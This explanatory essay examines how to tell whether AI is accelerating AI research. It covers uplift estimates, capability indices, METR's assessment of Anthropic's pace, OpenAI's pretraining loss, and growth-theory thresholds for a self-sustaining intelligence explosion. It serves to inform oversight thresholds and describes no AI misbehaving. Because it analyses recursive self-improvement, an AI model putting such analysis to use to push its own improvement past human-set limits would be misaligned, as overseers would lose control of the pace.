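Kwa estimates uplift without asking anyone how productive they feel. He starts from Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person, and asks how much more research that code could represent. His simplest model has the same form as the one for labor and computing power:

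uplift = M^b

M is the growth in code output, and b is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If b is a half, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

The formula also assumes a moderate elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Kwa tries other elasticities and finds that they barely change the answer.

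| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding needed to explain 8 times the code | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding and more on whatever is holding them up, so they would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output. The uplift is close to 2.8 in both cases.

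Kwa rules out the lowest elasticities because he doubts that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 from public software projects, which would require coding to be about 270 times as fast. Either code and other work are easier to substitute at Anthropic than at the stages of software production they studied, or much of Anthropic's new code is worth less than its old code.

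The second possibility is a serious problem for Kwa's method. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4. He combines this adjustment with a more detailed model, in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, and gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. People may also write barely useful code, or write more code because coding with AI is fun.

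But AI also helps with other work. If it made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

If a is 0.55, an uplift of 2.5 gives a pace of about 1.7 times, the same as AI's estimated contribution to Anthropic's acceleration in October. The match is partly luck, since Kwa used code from the spring and AI had improved by the autumn. But it shows that doubling the pace requires far less than a twelvefold uplift.

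### Could an uplift figure mark the start of takeoff?

None of the existing figures is good enough to date the start of a takeoff. If the threshold were twofold uplift, the median answer in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey would put the start in February 2026. In METR's survey of technical workers that spring, whether uplift had reached twofold depends on which question about value we use. Kwa's estimate puts Anthropic past twofold by the second quarter, unless its new code is much longer or less useful than the old. METR's second trial never showed a doubling, but it left out many of the people and tasks most likely to show one.

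Self-reports are also easy to influence. A company can change the median answer by rewording a question or polling only its most enthusiastic users, without anyone lying. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that even with access to all of the company's data, it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up its research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

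A better figure would need a new kind of trial that assigns people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI. METR is considering this option, which would stop participants from withholding the tasks where AI helps most. More volunteers would refuse to take part, but a company could make participation a normal duty for a month. Both groups would get the same research goals and the same computing power per person. Reviewers would then judge the value of the results without knowing which group produced them, so extra code and unnecessary charts wouldn't count.

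Such a trial could be fairly small because the disputed differences are large. Suppose one researcher's output typically differs from another's by a factor of two, and the company puts 20 people in each group. If the true uplift is 4, the trial would usually give a result between 2.6 and 6.2. If it is 12, the result would usually be between 7.8 and 18. A one-month trial with 40 people could therefore distinguish a fourfold uplift from a twelvefold one, but not a 1.8-fold uplift from a twofold one.

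The main obstacle to running trials is the output lost when people work without AI. If uplift really is fourfold, each person who works without AI for a month loses three-quarters of their normal output, so 20 people would lose 15 months' worth. METR points out that this loss grows as AI gets better.

A company could save money by running the trial once a year and using surveys in between. Trial participants would also answer the survey, so the company could calculate how much people exaggerate and correct later surveys for it. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that has compared experimental results with self-reports for the same people on the same measure. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge other people's output more accurately than those people judge their own. It also suggests asking people what payment they would accept to lose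 AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them, so that they have a reason to answer carefully.

To set the threshold at the right level, the company would still need to know a. It could estimate a by giving some teams twice the usual computing power and comparing their output with that of similar teams. Under the simple model, doubling computing power would raise output by 41% if a is 0.5 and by about 65% if a is 0.28. Without this measurement, a threshold of fourfold uplift could mean a pace anywhere from 30% faster to slightly more than twice as fast.

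## The pace of progress: detecting an acceleration and finding its cause

A threshold on the pace of progress avoids this conversion, because it looks directly at how fast models improve:

pace of progress = rate of improvement now / rate of improvement in the baseline period

The pace of progress is the current rate of improvement divided by the rate in an earlier baseline period. If models gained 10 points a year in that period and gain 20 now, the pace is 2. A takeoff is an acceleration, so this ratio is closer to its definition than any count of code or tasks. But the result depends on the scale and the baseline period, and a few new models are rarely enough to distinguish a faster trend from luck. Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's work on AI.

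### How an index combines benchmarks

No single benchmark can track a trend for long, because benchmarks saturate. Researchers therefore combine many of them into a capabilities index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, AECI.

Epoch AI explains the usual method in describing a mathematics index that it put on a scale comparable to the ECI's. Each question has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. Each model has an ability, θ. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

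1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer finds the values of a, b and θ that best match all the recorded answers. An old model and a new one may have no tests in common, but a model from the years between links them because it took some of the tests each one took. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Those two numbers are arbitrary, but the choice doesn't matter, because stretching the whole scale multiplies every rate by the same amount and leaves their ratio unchanged. The shape of the scale is a bigger problem. Suppose three models, released a year apart, answer 50%, 73% and 88% of a set of equally hard questions.

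| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Second gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 50 | 73 | 88 | 0.65 |
| Ability (θ, with a = 1 and b = 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Odds of a right answer | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

Progress across the same three models slows down, stays steady or accelerates depending on the scale used to measure it. The ability scale is convenient because progress on it has followed fairly straight lines for years at a time, which makes a bend easy to see, but it isn't necessarily the true measure of capability.

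If hard tasks lie far apart on the scale, a model gains more points by progressing from one to the next. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that when METR analyzed Anthropic's scores, its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it assumed task difficulty was distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

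In April 2026, Epoch AI checked four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves of score against time.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|---|
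| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, with at most one break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
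| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. They appeared in 2024.

A curve that can bend will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, because it can follow the noise. Epoch AI therefore used cross-validation, which tests how well each curve predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later results. It then added the later observations one at a time, refitting the curves after each. It ranked the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. It also removed observations to see whether the ranking depended on one or two models, and prepared the data in four different ways. One of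 these draws straight lines between successive record scores, so that a company can't appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. Fitting reasoning models separately from other models predicted these three best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The fourth, WeirdML, had not accelerated, and a single straight line fitted it best. This may be because companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

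Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to date a takeoff. The data up to April 2026 could not rule out either a single shift to a steeper straight line, after which the pace may stay constant, or an exponential or hyperbolic curve, on which the pace will keep rising.

Epoch AI also could not isolate a single cause. Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies began to use more computing power on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. These are all changes in how people train and run models, and none requires AI to do AI research.

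### Twice as fast as when?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index accelerated in April 2024 and was 90% faster over the next two years than over the previous two. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. A threshold of 1.9 times the 2022–2024 rate on the Epoch index would date the start of takeoff to spring 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research. The same growth would have looked normal against a baseline that began that summer.

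The choice of baseline matters even more after several accelerations. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year for two years, by 19 points a year for the next year and a half, and then by 38 points a year. The latest pace is 3.8 times the first rate, 2 times the second, and 2.7 times the average of the whole earlier period. All three ratios correctly measure how much progress has sped up, so a threshold needs a stated, fixed baseline.

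### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of pace comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The data it saw included test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, headcount, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

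METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress as in the previous two.

That interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of scale or of which models to include. METR's overall judgment accounts for these choices and also draws on non-public evidence. Its central estimate is the doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the team accepted that estimate, which applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

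Different sets of models give different answers.

| Models included | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's calculation, before METR added newer unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models, including the newer unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The unreleased models account for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9, and they also affect whether the acceleration looks lasting. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Claude Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Much of the case for a lasting acceleration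 therefore depends on a few models that nobody outside Anthropic has tested.

The change may also combine a one-time jump with a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

When analysts include unreleased models, the way they date them also affects the measured pace. Suppose a company always uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. If an analyst dates the model at the start of a year by its release and the model at the end by its first internal use, a full year of progress appears to take nine months, and the pace seems to rise by a third even though it hasn't changed. METR dated the unreleased models from the day most employees could use them, which is sensible as long as the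 dates of older models are comparable.

The figure for all developers is 1.4, so the acceleration may be specific to Anthropic. METR suggests the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Neither explanation establishes whether OpenAI or Google accelerated in the same way, and no outsider has had comparable access to their data.

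The AECI also relies disproportionately on tasks with checkable answers, which Naam considers a poor guide to real-world work. METR accepts that this could make its estimate too high. But it also saw signs that AECI growth had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, so the estimate could instead be too low.

### How long a doubling takes to show

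Even with a good index, an observer can't recognize a faster trend on the day it begins. Anthropic's earlier trend was about 13.6 AECI points a year. If that pace doubled, models would be only about 3.4 points above the old trend after three months.

Individual models also score above or below the trend, because they differ in size and training and because the tests are noisy. Suppose this scatter has a standard deviation of 3 points. A common rule is to flag results two standard deviations from the expected value, which here means 6 points above the old trend. About one model in 44 would score that high by chance.

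| Months since the pace doubled | Expected points above the old trend | Chance that a new model is at least 6 points above it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 19% |
| 6 | 6.8 | 61% |
| 9 | 10.2 | 92% |
| 12 | 13.6 | 99% |

A typical model crosses the 6-point line after a little over five months, but an observer who wants at least a 90% chance of detecting the change from one model has to wait almost nine months.

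Using several models together helps an observer detect an acceleration. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months, and the observer knows the old trend exactly and when the pace might have changed. A line fitted to all the later models would typically be two standard errors steeper than the old trend by the third model, six months after the change. With a model every month, this would take four months.

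But this calculation requires the new line to start where the old one ended. If one breakthrough may have lifted all the later models by the same amount, the new line can start at any height, and only its steepness counts as evidence of a faster pace. With a new model every two months, it then takes five models, or ten months, to detect a doubled slope. METR's data covered about a year after the apparent break, so METR drew its conclusion about as early as this kind of evidence allowed.

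The delay also depends on how much progress speeds up. At 1.3 times the old pace, the bottom of METR's range, a typical model would take almost 18 months to get 6 points above the old trend. At 3 times the old pace, it would take less than three months. A very fast takeoff is therefore easier to detect, but it leaves less time to respond.

Lowering the bar shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Even with a bar of 6 points, a company that finishes six models a year has a 13% chance that at least one will clear it by luck. With a bar of 3 points, one model in six would clear it by luck, so a false alarm within a year would be more likely than not.

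Analysis and publication add to the delay, even for evaluators with inside access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, but it was published in November, nearly four months later.

### Two hard cases: Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

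Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, just short of the 6-point bar. Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 above it.

If the pace had doubled six months before the two models appeared, both should have been about 6.8 points above the old trend, and with no change, they should have been on it. They averaged 3.4 points above it, halfway between the two predictions. Mythos Preview is as far from the old trend as Opus 4.7 is from the doubled one, so assuming equal scatter, the two models support both explanations equally well.

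Looking at either model alone would have been misleading. An observer might have announced a takeoff after seeing only Mythos Preview, but would have dismissed the idea after seeing only Opus 4.7. Mythos also belongs to a larger size class than Opus, and adding a larger size of model can raise the best score without changing how fast models of any given size improve.

Anthropic gave another reason not to treat Mythos Preview as the start of a takeoff. In a passage quoted in a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis, the company attributed the acceleration to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from the models available at the time. It said it would keep monitoring whether the acceleration continued and whether AI had contributed to it.

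If Anthropic is right, the jump was real but was not evidence of AI accelerating AI research. No one could have learned this from the index score, because better models score higher whether humans or AI came up with the ideas behind them.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Instead of combining tests, an observer can use a more basic measurement, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this log-perplexity. Lower is better, and 0 would mean perfect prediction.

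*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of about 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's latest internal model.

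This is a far larger acceleration than the one on Anthropic's index, but it depends heavily on the baseline. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, so loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out no more than a year apart. The 2026 rate is at most about twice the rate between those two models. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's loss almost three years later. The ratio is 7.1 because the baseline averages the early fall with the long, almost flat period that followed.

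Some of the plateau may be a measurement artifact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one contains more text to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. That would hide progress during the baseline period and exaggerate the acceleration afterward. Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen code to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

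The scale is also hard to interpret because loss cannot fall to zero. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible loss were 0.6, going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and going from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 almost half of the rest. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to produce larger gains in ability as models approach this limit, which would make a simple ratio of yearly falls in loss misleading.

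Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in December when he published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he compared.

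| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's AECI scores rose by 22 points while loss hardly moved, because the gains in o1 and o3 came from reasoning. A threshold on loss would have missed the whole acceleration of 2024. It would also have flagged GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, AECI scores rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet at almost the same loss.

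Loss is still useful alongside an index. It doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do, and a company can use the same test set for its models for years. Companies can also compare results if they use the same text and tokens, as Microsoft did when it reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data. If loss and an index both start improving faster, the improvement probably isn't limited to a few kinds of task that companies train for.

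### Was AI the cause?

A pace threshold needs a separate test of cause, because progress can accelerate mainly for reasons other than AI. OpenAI's curve shows a sevenfold acceleration in 2026, which the company attributes in a footnote mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. It attributes a smaller part to automation, though AI had made meaningful design contributions to the newest models.

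gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains how this could happen. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use computing power that it had not yet been able to exploit. The loss curve would then be flat for two years and steep for a few months even if researchers had worked at the same speed throughout. Measured from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of only 0.04 to 0.05 a year, which fits this explanation. But someone would have to date the individual research advances to show that it is right.

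METR tried to separate the causes at Anthropic. After seeing the company's data on training compute, it was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. Kaplan has since disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. This suggests that their gains did not depend on very large training runs, but outsiders would need the same figure for earlier models to check METR's conclusion.

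Hiring is harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, according to Brinsa. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Hiring and AI could both have contributed, since new staff also use AI, and dividing the credit between them would then be partly arbitrary. Anthropic's employees did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

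METR subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives the most serious rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may have reached large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration across the industry, the companies that sped up in 2024 should have sped up again. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each appear to have had one doubling.

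This fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 times for all developers, and METR allows for other causes in late 2025. But if non-AI causes had already sped up progress then, and AI added much more by October 2026, the pace should have kept rising during that year. Yet METR's main fit uses one constant slope for the whole period. Either the non-AI causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or the pace did keep rising and the data are too noisy to show it. METR saw some evidence that certain growth rates had increased further, which supports the second explanation, but readers can't inspect most of it.

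Tests of AI working alone give only weak evidence that AI has a large effect on the pace of progress. In METR's NanoGPT speedrun test, the best agent made only a small gain, and according to The Decoder, the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. But AI at Anthropic mostly assists people, and an agent that would make little progress alone can still save a researcher a day or two on an experiment.

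Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

- Timing: if AI is the cause, progress should speed up some months after a much better research assistant becomes available inside a company, since the models it helps to build take time to train.
- Comparison: companies and teams that use AI more should accelerate more, after adjusting for computing power and hiring.
- Records of individual advances: for each improvement in a new model, the company would note who had the idea, who tested it, and whether it would have happened as soon without AI.
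- Withdrawal: if teams that give up AI for a few months keep up with the rest, AI was not the cause.

METR had some of this information, including data that linked progress to particular employees, but the public doesn't. Readers can redraw the AECI graph, as dprkay did, and argue about where the trend changed, but they can't check how METR ruled out computing power, how it arrived at 80%, or why it saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months. METR admits that the public must rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together. Anthropic's McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. His concern is reasonable,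 but readers would need that information to judge whether AI is the cause.

Whether a threshold has been crossed can depend on whether it counts the total acceleration or only the part AI caused. If AI accounts for a share s of the acceleration, and the effects of the separate causes multiply, AI's own contribution is the total pace, expressed as a multiple of the earlier pace, raised to the power s.

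| Total pace | AI's contribution if s = 50% | AI's contribution if s = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

On METR's central estimate, Anthropic had roughly met a threshold of "twice the baseline rate, from any cause" by October 2026, but not one of "twice the baseline rate because of AI". Meeting the second threshold would take a total pace of about 2.4 times the baseline rate if AI accounts for 80% of the speedup on a log scale, and 4 times if it accounts for half.

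## When the feedback sustains itself: thresholds from growth theory

A doubling in the pace of AI progress could be a one-time increase or the start of an acceleration in which each advance speeds up the next. Many theorists care mainly about the second. Their threshold is the point where each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls what follows a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips.

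### A model of software that improves itself

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe invention in general. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let E be research effort. Software improves at the rate

dS/dt = E^a × S^(1 − b)

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas run out. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate:

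growth rate of S = E^a / S^b

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies add staff and equipment. Once AI does all of it, E depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If we set E equal to S, the growth rate becomes S^(a − b). Growth then speeds up as the software improves if a is larger than b, and slows down if a is smaller. Researchers call the ratio a/b r, so the threshold is r = 1.

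Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling of S takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − a) times as long as the one before. If a is 1.2, each doubling is about 13% shorter than the last, so the second takes about 5.2 months. If a is 0.7, each is about 23% longer, so the second takes about 7.4 months.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 7.4 months |
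| Third | 4.5 months | 9.1 months |
| Fourth | 4.0 months | 11.2 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 13.8 months |
| First ten in total (about 1,000-fold) | 2.9 years | 15 years |

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. Nobody expects that, and the model must stop working before then.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed also depends on a and b separately. For example, if a is 1 and b is larger, an r of 0.7 makes each doubling take 35% longer than the last, rather than 23%.

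### Estimates of r

We can estimate r from historical data, before AI does all the research. If software efficiency has grown by a steady percentage each year, E^a must have grown as fast as S^b, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of this kind, most of them from Epoch AI.

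| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last estimate is the roughest. It divides a typical 28% yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by the about 7% yearly growth in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates.

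Forethought argues that these figures leave out the gains from improving a model after its main training and the value of entirely new abilities. Each might double r, so Forethought's best guess for r in current AI research is between 1 and 4. But computing power grew throughout the period the data cover, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. For an explosion on fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2.

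That range includes both outcomes. It also depends on judgment-based adjustments that are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1. The data count researchers without accounting for skill, and the image recognition estimate measures the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using one.

A newer estimate supports the same conclusion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite work by Ho and Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

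Progress could still be fast with an r below 1. Forethought considers a case where AI has just taken over all the research and the first doubling of software takes a month. The first five doublings would take about 73 days with an r of 3 and about 300 days with an r of 0.7. Even at the slower rate, software would improve 32-fold in under a year.

### While people still do some of the research

These estimates describe what would happen if AI did everything. To apply the model now, we need one more number, k, the percentage by which research effort rises when software gets 1% better. At full automation k is 1, and with no help from AI it is 0. Replacing E with S^k in the model gives a general condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

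loop strength = r × k, which must exceed 1

Below 1, the feedback still speeds up progress. With a loop strength of 0.5, every 1% improvement eventually leads to another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If human effort and computing power keep growing as before, the pace of progress therefore settles at

1 / (1 − loop strength)

times what it would be without feedback. A strength of 0.2 makes progress 1.25 times as fast, 0.5 makes it twice as fast, and 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. None of these would sustain an acceleration by itself.

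METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is therefore not evidence that the threshold is near. If AI's contribution alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, the loop strength would be about 0.4. It could be higher if recent models have not yet had their full effect, or lower if spending on computing power explains more of the gain than METR allows, as critics mentioned by Hyperdimensional suspect.

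### Burtsev's ratio

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies the same balance but adds two practical details. Some of AI's contribution never reaches the next model, and the rest takes time to get there. His ratio is

R = (share of the gain that gets through × gain in research productivity) / rate at which research gets harder

Suppose a small improvement in AI could make research 10% more productive, but slow reviews and failed tests waste half of that, leaving a 5% gain. If the same improvement uses up enough easy ideas to make further progress 4% harder, R is 5/4, or 1.25. If it makes further progress 6% harder, R is 0.83. A company could therefore cross the threshold without a better AI model, by checking and using its AI's work more efficiently. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress but doesn't change R.

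A system can also cross 1 long before anyone sees an acceleration. Just above the threshold, a small extra gain in capability grows at a yearly rate of about

h × (R − 1) / (1 + h × R × T)

where h is how fast research is getting harder per year and T is the delay, in years, before an improvement helps with the next one. At the start of Burtsev's scenarios, h is about 0.083 and T is half a year. If R were 1.1, the extra gain would grow by only 0.8% a year and take almost 90 years to double.

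In his simulations, little happens at the threshold itself. He assumes that human-level AI (AGI) is halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence is 80% of the way, and he sets the speed so that AGI would take 24 years without feedback. The dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The highest ratios below follow from his formula.

| Strength of feedback | Highest R reached | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
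|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 53 |
| Moderate | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With moderate feedback, R barely exceeds 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, yet AGI arrives 11 years early. If R had peaked at 0.99, the dates would have been almost the same. In this model, the AGI date depends heavily on how strong the feedback is, but not on exactly when R passes 1. R eventually falls in every scenario because good ideas run out, though a new approach to AI could raise it again.

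The ratio for one company can also be misleading, because companies learn from each other's papers, software and former staff. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 of a further improvement through that company's own research and 0.5 through the other's. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they turn each improvement into 1.1 more. The industry is then past the threshold, and a regulator who checked the companies one at a time would miss it. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, developers who share freely get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for secretive ones, even though the sharing developers put in 20% less effort.

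### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and computing power, which gives an r of 1. Each tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. To keep the loop going, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

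The recent figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that works out to 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56. The economists think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and note that human labor is only one part of research effort.

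Naam is much more skeptical. He estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Noah Smith, who published the estimate on his blog, summarizes the reasoning in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*:

1. OpenAI's agents can do only short stretches of research unaided, so AI adds less to research effort than its benchmark scores suggest.
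2. Research has diminishing returns, so each increase in AI's ability buys a smaller speedup than the last.
3. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money, which the loop does not supply by itself.
4. Progress has shown no sign of accelerating.

The fourth point is wrong according to Epoch AI's figures from that April and METR's from November, though an acceleration does not show that the feedback loop is anywhere near 1. The first point is the strongest, but it leaves out the work that AI does with human help.

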